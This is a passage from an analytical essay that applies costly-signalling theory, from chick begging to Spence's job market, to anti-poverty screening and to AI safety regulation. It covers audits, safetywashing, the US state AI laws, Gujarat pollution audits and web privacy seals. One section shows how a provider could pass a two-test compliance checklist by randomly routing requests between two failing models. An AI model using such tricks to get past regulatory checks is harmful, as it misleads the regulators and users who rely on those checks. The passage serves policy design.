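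In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a mild ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages during the expansion of a cash programme for very poor families. The programme paid an average of about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, chosen at random, families had to travel to a registration site and wait to take a test based on their assets, such as the type of roof and whether they owned a motorbike. In the other half, officials drew up a list of likely recipients, visited them at home and automatically enrolled those who passed the same test.

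Recipients in the villages with applications were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the villages with automatic enrolment. The very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the transfer, even though only about 60% of them applied. The researchers estimate that, for the same budget and after counting the cost of applying, applications reduced the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor households fall below the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more than automatic enrolment. Only 73 sampled households in the application villages and 86 in the others became recipients, so some estimates are imprecise.

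Applying cost a household only about $1.70 on average in time and money, but this was enough to screen people because an asset test followed. Local meetings had explained that the programme was for the very poor, and a household with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of passing. Alatas and colleagues conclude that most better-off households didn't apply because they expected to fail.

A check like this lowers the minimum honest cost. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a false claim is worth 10 units if it always succeeds. If it succeeds one time in twenty, it is worth 0.5 units, so an ordeal slightly above that is enough to deter it. Someone who would gain 100 units from the transfer will still apply even if the check wrongly rejects more than half of the needy. In Indonesia, even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing.

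The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. Moving it about 1.6 kilometres closer brought in roughly 15% more applicants, with no detectable change in how poor they were. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest change, but they don't support making it harder to apply once applicants already face a small burden and a check.

The study compared two ways of finding the poorest families, and no village tried giving the money to everyone. Since the programme was for about the poorest 5%, a universal payment from the same budget would have been very small. A signal is most likely to be worthwhile when need is rare and the transfer is worth far more than the cost of applying, as was the case here.

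### When hassle keeps out the needy

An ordeal can also screen out the poor rather than the rich. A rich person's time may be worth more, but a poor person may find forms and queues harder to manage because of illness, less education or not having a car.

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found evidence of this in *Who Is Screened Out?*, a 2019 study of closures of US Social Security field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office closed later. Closures reduced applications by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits by 16%. If half of applicants had succeeded before the closures, 100 applications and 50 awards would become 90 applications and 42 awards. Eight of the ten missing applicants would then have qualified, compared with half of applicants overall.

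The losses were greatest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. The closures were not designed to screen applicants, but they show how extra hassle can keep people from getting aid when those who qualify also find it hardest to apply.

Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo found the opposite pattern in *Take-Up and Targeting*, also from 2019. They ran an experiment in Pennsylvania with about 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for food stamps but not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who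 enrolled on their own, so the obstacles to enrolling had kept out the less needy among the eligible.

This doesn't show that the obstacles were worth keeping. The letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, so many people had stayed away because they didn't know they qualified. Someone who has never heard of a benefit hasn't weighed it against the trouble of applying, so their failure to apply is a poor sign of low need.

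### Taxes and caps on signals

One remedy for a wasteful signal is to tax it. In Spence's market, suppose the government taxes schooling at 1 per unit and divides the revenue equally among all workers. A unit of schooling now costs a less able worker 2 instead of 1, so half a unit is enough to deter imitation. An able worker gives up 0.25 in real effort and resources and pays 0.5 in tax. The total is higher than before, but only the 0.25 is wasted, because the tax is returned to workers. The table assumes that half of all workers are less able and that employers have adjusted to each policy.

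| Policy | Able workers keep | Less able workers keep | Real cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Tax of 1 per unit of schooling | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| Tax of 9 per unit of schooling | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.025 |
| Schooling capped at 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| No schooling allowed | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

As the schooling tax rises, the real cost approaches zero and everyone's income approaches what it would be without signalling, but employers can still tell who is able. A tax on higher wages can do the same, because it reduces what a less able worker would gain by pretending. A 50% tax on pay above 1 gives the same result as the schooling tax in the second row.

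All workers gain from the tax if fewer than half of them are less able, but able workers lose if more than half are. When 80% of workers are less able, a tax of 1 reduces what an able worker keeps from 1.5 to 1.35, so able workers have reason to oppose the tax even though it reduces waste.

A tax also works badly if schooling teaches something useful, because it then discourages learning as well as signalling. Workers may switch to an untaxed signal, such as an unpaid internship. A payment separates people by ability only if they all find it equally easy to pay. An application fee for a poverty programme would waste nothing if the programme returned it through larger transfers, but the neediest people might not have the cash.

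A cap is useful when the customary signal is higher than it needs to be. If employers expect 1.9 units of schooling, a cap at just over 1 saves each able worker about 0.45 with no loss of information. A lower cap can backfire. At a cap of 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which a quarter of less able workers also buy the schooling, and employers respond by paying schooled workers 1.8 instead of 2. Able workers then keep less than without the cap, and workers as a group spend more on schooling. Similarly, chicks in the hybrid equilibrium can lose more in total by begging when each cry does them less harm.

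A complete ban avoids this problem, and in Spence's basic example it gives the highest total income. But it prevents employers from matching workers to jobs, which is a net loss if identifying an able worker raises output by more than the schooling costs. The equivalent of a ban for aid is giving to everyone, which becomes expensive when few people are needy.

Judging by the Indonesian programme, a direct check could replace most of the signal, as audits and certificates are meant to do. This works if honest applicants pass much more often than dishonest ones and the check costs less than the hardship it replaces. If the check is close to random, a false claim is almost as likely to succeed as a true one, and the programme again needs a large ordeal to keep false claimants away.

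## When a required display of AI safety would be pure waste

An AI developer usually knows more about its system's safety than the regulators, customers and members of the public who have to decide whether to trust it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of the leading AI companies, responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims and spend less. One apparent remedy is a law requiring every developer to make a costly display of safety, such as a long report, a set of tests or a licensing procedure. Whether anyone learns from such a display depends on what developers of safe and unsafe systems each gain and lose by making it.

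### From chicks to AI developers

The developer is the signaller, and its type is whether its system is safe. The donor is whoever can approve the system, such as a regulator that permits its release or a customer that buys it. Approval takes the place of the meal.

A chick's cry is a claim of need, but a developer's display is a claim of quality, as in Grafen's model of the peacock's tail or Spence's model of the job market. A needy chick gains more from a meal than a healthy one does, but approval isn't necessarily worth more to a developer whose system is safe, because customers who can't tell the difference will pay the same for an unsafe one. If approval is worth V to every developer and the display costs each of them c, they all display when c is below V and none do when it is above, so no value of c makes only the safe developers display.

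In some conditions of the laboratory game in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, a strong signal cost everyone 1,500 forints more than a weak one, but winning was worth only 1,200, so theory predicted that nobody would send the strong one.

A careless developer may even gain more from approval than a careful one, because it spends less on safeguards and so earns more from each sale. A display that costs both the same would then drive out the careful developer first.

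Shared exposure to harm can play the part of k. Suppose an unsafe system causes harm H once it is in use, and a share s of this falls on the developer, for example through lost customers. Approval is then worth V to a developer with a safe system and V − sH to one with an unsafe system. A display that costs both the same can separate them if

V > c > V − sH

The minimum cost that keeps the display honest is V − sH, which has the same form as b − kd in the Sidney game. If V is 6 and the developer's share of the harm, sH, is 3, the display has to cost at least 3. If sH is greater than V, the developer doesn't want approval for an unsafe system, so a free statement is enough.

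This works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Exposure also deters only a developer that knows its system is unsafe. Unlike a chick, which can feel its own hunger, a developer may not know how its system will behave after release. One that wrongly believes its system is safe will pay for the display as readily as a careful one. But some displays are useful in a way that begging isn't, because a developer can learn about its system from a test.

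### What a requirement changes

When a display is voluntary, the donor can learn from who chooses to make it. A legal requirement removes this choice, and if every developer has to bear the same cost however safe its system is, complying shows only that a developer wants to stay in business. A requirement can even destroy information. If careful developers paid for audits and careless ones didn't, customers could tell them apart by this alone. Once the law makes every developer pay for an audit, customers can learn only from the results.

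Developers can still avoid the requirement by leaving the market, but those with the least to gain from approval will leave first, and these may be small developers rather than careless ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides a language model and the firms that build products on it. In its analysis, minimum safety levels generally don't reduce investment in safety, but if the rules are too strict, the firms may stop using the language model or the provider may leave the market. The paper assumes that audits enforce the rules perfectly, so it doesn't consider unsafe systems that pass.

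A requirement can help where developers would otherwise hide unfavourable information. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how people choose AI systems when they know little about their quality, compares AI disclosure with nutrition labels. When labels are voluntary, makers of good products tend to use them and makers of bad ones often don't. Mandatory labels shift demand and improve welfare because shoppers can see the bad attributes too. AI developers can similarly publish their best test results and say little about limitations.

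Printing a nutrition label costs the makers of healthy and unhealthy food about the same, but the label is informative because its numbers differ between foods. A required display of AI safety can work the same way if its contents depend on how safe the system is, and readers would learn nothing more from it if it cost more.

### Four tests for pure waste

A required display is pure waste if four things are true of it:

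- producing it does not reduce risk;
- passing does not depend on safety;
- nobody makes a different decision because of it;
- nobody is later punished for false statements in it.

If any of these is false, the display may bring some benefit, which then has to be weighed against its cost.

A developer that has to test its system may find a fault and repair it, which reduces risk even if no outsider reads the results. Paperwork alone may not reduce risk. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor, an organisation that uses its system and a regulator. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and, separately, how much effort to put into preventing harm. The regulator's minimum standard applies only to the first choice, so a vendor could meet it without making harm any less likely. But a system that is easier to audit is also more likely to leave evidence when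 something goes wrong. If the regulator uses that evidence to punish vendors, vendors have a reason to prevent harm.

Some requirements could make AI less safe, which is worse than wasting money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that develops a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the second company can leave the final product less safe than no minimum would, although well-placed minimums can make it safer.

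Whether a developer has to be safe to pass a test depends partly on who sets it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories and finds that the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A careless laboratory could pass by setting itself an easy standard. A law that only required developers to follow their own safety policies would have the same weakness.

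Even an accurate result is useless if everyone ignores it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of AI systems, but accepts the objection that certificates may not change developers' behaviour if buyers don't care enough about them. It responds that certification has to work alongside regulation and market pressure.

Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies and governments cut corners on safety partly because they fear that their rivals are doing so. A credible display by one developer could therefore make another more careful, even if no regulator or buyer acted on it.

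Later punishment can make a statement informative even if it costs nothing to write, because only liars are punished, but someone has to discover the lie. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false claims, such as a laboratory misleading auditors about which model they are testing. Voluntary pledges often carry no comparable penalty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

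### An approval decision in numbers

Suppose 80% of AI systems are safe. Approving a safe system benefits society by 10, approving an unsafe one harms it by 30, and refusing a system does neither. These figures are invented and include the developer's own gains and losses. A display costs c for each system that goes through it.

If the regulator approves everything, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per system. If every developer must also produce a display that reveals nothing, the regulator still approves everything and the result falls to 2 − c.

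Now suppose the display is a test that every safe system passes and half of the unsafe ones fail. The regulator approves the systems that pass, and the result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − c = 5 − c. The test is worthwhile if it costs less than 3 per system.

Voluntary separation, in which only developers with safe systems choose to make the display, could do better still, because the regulator would approve those systems and no others. The result is 8 − 0.8c, since only the 80% of developers with safe systems make the display. This is better than approving everything if c is below 7.5.

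The table repeats the calculation with 95% of systems safe, and then with the harm from an unsafe system raised to 300.

| Arrangement | 80% safe, harm 30 | 95% safe, harm 30 | 95% safe, harm 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | approve all: 2 | approve all: 8 | refuse all: 0 |
| Required display that reveals nothing | 2 − c | 8 − c | −c |
| Required test that catches half the unsafe systems | 5 − c | 8.75 − c | 2 − c |
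| Voluntary perfect separation | 8 − 0.8c | 9.5 − 0.95c | 9.5 − 0.95c |
| Separation is worthwhile if c is below | 7.5 | about 1.6 | 10 |

When unsafe systems are rare and the harm they do is moderate, the regulator loses little by approving everything, so even perfect information is worth only 1.5 per system. If the possible harm is 300, approving everything would lose an average of 5.5 per system, and the regulator does better by approving nothing. A signal that identifies the safe systems then lets the regulator approve them and gain all their benefits, so it is worth almost any cost up to the full benefit of 10.

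People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about how much an informative display is worth. They should still agree that a display that reveals nothing is wasteful, because it leaves society worse off by c in every column, however great the danger. If the regulator responds to such a display by approving systems it would otherwise have refused, the result in the last column is −5.5 − c, which is worse than pure waste.

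A test can also detect real danger without changing any decision. At a harm of 300, the regulator approves a system only if it is more than about 97% likely to be safe. If 95% of systems are safe to begin with, a system that passes the test is 97.4% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval. If only 80% are safe, a system that passes is 89% likely to be safe, and the regulator still refuses them all. The test is then wasted unless developers use the results to make their systems safer.

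False alarms can have a similar effect when most systems are safe. Suppose a test flags half of the unsafe systems and a quarter of the safe ones. If 95% of systems are safe, about 90% of the flagged ones are safe. At a harm of 30, the regulator approves any system with more than a 75% chance of being safe, so it does better to approve the flagged systems too.

### What separation would cost the developers

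The last two rows of the table assume that separation is possible at a cost of c. In the earlier example, approval is worth 6 to a developer with a safe system and 3 to one with an unsafe system, so the display must cost at least 3. At that cost, separation gives 5.6 per system when 80% of systems are safe, which is much better than approving everything. When 95% are safe, separation gives 6.65, but approving everything gives 8. As with chicks and job applicants, the required cost doesn't fall when the type that might lie becomes rarer.

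Careful developers can lose from the display even when society gains. Separation lowers a careful developer's payoff from 6 to 3 if the regulator would otherwise approve everything, but raises it from 0 to 3 if the regulator would otherwise approve nothing. A careful developer therefore has more reason to welcome a costly display if the public already distrusts AI.

### The case for costly signals

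Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made an influential case for costly signals in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were mainly concerned with how governments and companies can show their intentions and avoid dangerous misunderstandings. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it breaks its promise or fails to carry out its threat, and they describe four kinds:

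- *tying hands*, such as a public commitment to test AI models, which would be embarrassing to break;
- *sunk costs*, which the sender bears from the start, such as licensing and registration requirements;
- *instalment costs*, which the sender goes on paying in the future, such as continuing verification of AI systems;
- *reducible costs*, which the sender pays at first but can recover later, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

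Only tying hands clearly fits the definition. A developer that pays for a licence bears the cost whether or not it keeps its promises. A licensing system may show that the government behind it takes AI risks seriously, but that doesn't mean the fee shows which licensed developers are careful. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about the costs differently from governments, and that costly signals have to be part of a wider strategy.

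In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same four kinds of cost to the harder problem of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly planned to do so would gain even more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, because trust would give it time to become dominant. It would therefore bear any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would, so its rivals could learn nothing from these costs.

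Patell and Guest think a penalty that a government pays only if it breaks its commitment is more promising. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than what it could gain by breaking its word, which could be enormous. A government's intentions might also change once it had that much power, so a signal that was honest when sent might not remain reliable.

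These arguments are about states, and some of the difficulties are smaller for companies. A court can make a company pay for a broken promise, but nobody may be able to punish a state that has become dominant. The argument about sunk costs carries over to companies more directly. If a careless developer gains as much from trust as a careful one, you cannot tell them apart by a fee that both pay, however large.

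Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, make a similar criticism of Zahavi's idea that cost itself keeps signals honest. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives cost a smaller role and recommends looking first for signals that are hard to fake. Only an agile gazelle can leap high in front of a predator, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. If a signal can be faked, a cost can help keep it honest, as long as it isn't too heavy for honest signallers.

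A voluntary decision by the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell why a company accepts a cost. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. The company gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic presumably gave up revenue, but a less careful company might do the same if it expected to gain enough trust or wanted to advertise how capable its model was. Holding the model back is not pure waste even if outsiders learn nothing about the company's motives, because fewer people can misuse it.

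### Safetywashing

Critics use the word *safetywashing* for displays that make AI look safer than it is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware safety washing*, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. It compares the problem to food labels such as "free-range" and "cage-free", whose real value is hard for shoppers to judge.

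A signal can mislead without anyone lying. Rosenstock points out that the staff who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but outsiders learn nothing from those principles about how the company will behave under commercial pressure. A company can also mislead people by publishing accurate results for the measures on which its product does well and leaving out related ones on which it does badly.

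Test scores can have the same defect. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) across dozens of models. Many scores rose closely with the models' general capabilities and the amount of computing used to train them. If the law required a minimum score on one of these benchmarks, a developer might pass simply by building a more capable model. The scores may still reflect safety, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes. But a buyer who already knows how capable a model is would learn little more from its score.

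Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and conceptual shortcomings, but they don't conclude that testing is pointless. They recommend borrowing methods from established fields of risk management, stating clearly what a benchmark cannot measure, and expressing results as probabilities.

Rewarding a score can make it less informative. Rosenstock illustrates this with the story of a British colonial government that offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. If approval depends on a score that developers can raise without making their systems safer, they will tend to raise it that way.

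AI may also make written evidence of safety easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who show their ability only through the quality of a piece of work. AI help saves less able people more effort than it saves able people, which makes imitation easier, and both groups may end up producing work of the same quality. The model is about ability rather than safety, but a long, polished safety report could lose its value as evidence in the same way.

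*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that companies often have more to gain from cues that make an AI system seem trustworthy than from disclosure that makes its output as easy as possible for users to check. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models how users and developers adapt to each other, and treats trust as a decision to check less often. It recommends that policymakers keep checking easy, because developers can otherwise shift growing risks onto their users. By this standard, a short report that lets an outsider repeat a test is better than a long one that only describes it.

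### When the same fee can separate

A cost that is the same for everyone can still help separate developers if what they get in return depends on evidence about their systems. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme in which each provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and the price it may charge depends on how its service performs in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that only providers that comply with its rules can expect to earn back the fee.

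Suppose the fee is 4, and a provider can earn 10 if its system passes the test and nothing if it fails. If a safe system passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, their providers can expect to earn 9 and 3. After the fee, the safe system's provider can expect to gain 5 and the unsafe system's provider to lose 1, so only the first enters the market. But if the test can't tell the systems apart and both pass 60% of the time, both providers can expect to gain 2 after the same fee, so both enter.

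The scheme relies on providers knowing how their systems are likely to perform and acting on what they expect to earn. A provider that overestimates the safety of its system will still enter. Singh and colleagues also prove that the scheme can separate providers perfectly only if no combination of rule-breaking systems produces a service that appears to comply.

Checklists often don't meet this condition. Suppose the rules require a score above 70 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 60, and another scores 60 and 90, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two models at random will score 75 on both tests and pass without improving either model. A regulator that sees only the results cannot block this trick without also refusing an honest provider whose single model scores 75 on both.

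Requiring an average score above 80 instead would close the loophole, because each of these models averages 75 and so does any mixture of them. But a model that scored 100 on one test and 62 on the other would then pass, even if the second test measured the danger that mattered most.

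## What required displays have revealed in practice

A regulator that sees only a company's test results may not notice that the company has gamed them. Researchers can sometimes compare what a company displays with an independent measurement, as they have done for pollution audits in India and privacy seals on websites. Both studies are relevant to the AI laws that three American states and the European Union have passed.

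### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the accuracy of these reports in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by sending technical staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to take the same measurements at the same places.

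For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but 59% were over it when rechecked. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings met the limits when rechecked, and auditors wrongly reported another 29% as meeting them. If we assume that auditors never invented a violation, a favourable reading was correct about 66% of the time. Someone who ignored the audits and assumed that every reading met the limit would have been right 56% of the time, so the audits added little information.

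Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would have cost to collect and analyse the samples, so auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, plant owners went to court to have the requirement abolished, but they lost. The audits were almost pure waste, since passing depended only weakly on pollution and hardly anyone acted on the results.

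Gujarat had rules that should have prevented auditors from misreporting. An auditor caught doing so could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could choose an auditor known to be lenient, so auditors had a reason to get that reputation.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 plants in their study, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent staff rechecked a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

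False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. On the same assumption as before, a favourable reading was now correct about 92% of the time. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More accurate reports might have had little effect under a regulator less willing to act on them.

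The new audits cost almost twice as much as the old ones, even before the cost of the rechecks. In the Sidney game, the parent learns nothing extra from a cry that reduces the caller's fitness by more than the minimum. In Gujarat, the extra money could buy information because it paid for measurements that auditors had been skipping. Whether the reform was worth the money depends on how much harm the prevented pollution would have done and how much the plants spent to prevent it.

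The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and carry on as before. Plants could still look for a lenient auditor if rechecks were introduced without random assignment. The full package did not end false reporting. For airborne particles, 39% of the new audit readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

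### Privacy seals that untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold

Unlike the compulsory display in Gujarat, web privacy seals were voluntary, which should have made them more informative. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this with data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware.

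Edelman compared roughly half a million popular sites and found that 2.5% of those without a seal from the certifier TRUSTe were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 5.4% of those with one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The pattern remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

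TRUSTe's seal could cost as much as $7,999 a year, but the fee did not keep untrustworthy sites away. They may have had more to gain from looking safe than trustworthy ones, as a careless AI developer might. They also ran little risk of losing the seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 onwards required a site to change anything, and it had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

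A rival seal, BBBOnLine, cost about the same, at up to $7,000 a year, but its staff examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for sites without it. That difference could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy, so the evidence that the seal was informative is weak. It does seem to have avoided TRUSTe's problem, but the closer examination was slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

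TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This could be true without contradicting Edelman. A site that improved its privacy policy to get the seal might have become safer than it was before and still have been worse than the average site. The seal would then have reduced risk while misleading visitors about which sites to trust. Edelman's measure was also broader than TRUSTe's rules, which did not restrict how much email a site could send or what its downloads could contain. (He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

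A seal that gives visitors so little information should eventually lose its value, and sites should stop buying it. Edelman suggests that this takes a long time because some users learn slowly. He judged past members by their later behaviour and found that none of the 28 sites holding TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 holding it in January 2006. The trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could then profit from.

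### What the American AI laws require

California passed the first of the three state laws, SB 53, in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill and set up a working group to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law aims for more transparency, and its text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), states that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and the first to require an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

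All three laws concern the most advanced "frontier" models and the risk of catastrophe. The Illinois Senate passed a version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

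| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must show | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | A firm that the developer hires, from 2028 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general |
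| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's new office will be part of its Department of Financial Services and will have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Davis Polk, the office will also enforce some of the duties on large developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that legislators dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts of the Act required. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

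A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. Under the Illinois bill, this includes the level of capability at which the developer would consider a model a catastrophic risk, the precautions it would then take, how it stops outsiders from stealing the model, and how it manages risks from using the model inside the company. When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that already publishes this information in a system card (the technical report that usually accompanies a new model) meets this publication requirement, which therefore adds little burden for the developer and little new information for the public.

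Parts of the EU AI Act apply to developers of general-purpose models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups these provisions with the California and New York laws because they all generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Illinois adds verification by someone other than the developer.

### What compliance and false statements cost

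Nobody yet knows what an Illinois audit will cost, because developers don't have to buy one until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the delay as time to build the necessary expertise. Large developers will also split Illinois's cost of administering the law, and New York will charge them similarly for oversight. These charges are wasteful only if the oversight achieves nothing.

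The revenue threshold spares small companies the largest costs. If complying cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, this would be at most 1% of a covered developer's revenue. The threshold makes a careful small developer less likely to leave the market because of the cost, though some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply to smaller frontier developers too.

The cost of making a false statement does more than the cost of complying to separate careful developers from careless ones. The three state laws punish false statements, and California and Illinois also punish a developer that breaks its own framework. But the penalties are small for companies this large. The California Legislature cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that counts as large.

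If a false statement about a model's safety were worth $5 million to a developer, a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the state were certain to win in court. If the developer had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty alone would deter only false statements worth less than $100,000. A developer caught lying could also lose customers or face claims under other laws, and these losses may deter it more than the penalty does. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

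California and Illinois also exempt good-faith statements by developers that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, developers might publish as little as possible for fear of honest mistakes. The law can still punish a developer that knows its model is dangerous and claims otherwise, but not one that reasonably believed its model was safe and was wrong. The law may therefore separate careful developers from careless ones less well if courts treat a belief based on poor testing as reasonable.

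### Who chooses the AI auditor

The Illinois bill deals with some of the problems Duflo and colleagues found. It bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and requires the auditor to be competent in AI safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. An auditor can therefore gain from being lenient even though nobody pays it for a favourable report.

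Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years only if its report is favourable. It then has $10 million to gain from a false report. If there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the falsehood, honesty is in the auditor's interest only if it would lose more than $200 million when caught. If regular rechecks raised the chance to 20%, the loss would have to exceed only $50 million. If the state assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee, the report would not affect the auditor's future work, and a small penalty could keep it honest.

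These figures are invented. The problem may be worse for AI than for pollution, because Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of plants to work for, while an auditor of frontier AI has only a few possible clients and can't easily replace one that it offends. But the clients are famous, and a false report about one of them could ruin an auditor's reputation with everyone else.

An Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The bill does not require the auditor to test the model, whereas pollution auditors measured what came out of the plant. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent report by following it faithfully.

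The developer must publish that report within 30 days, but may first remove material as needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. These rules guard against real dangers, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help people misuse it, but they leave customers with less evidence for comparing developers.

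### Whether the documents separate careful developers from careless ones

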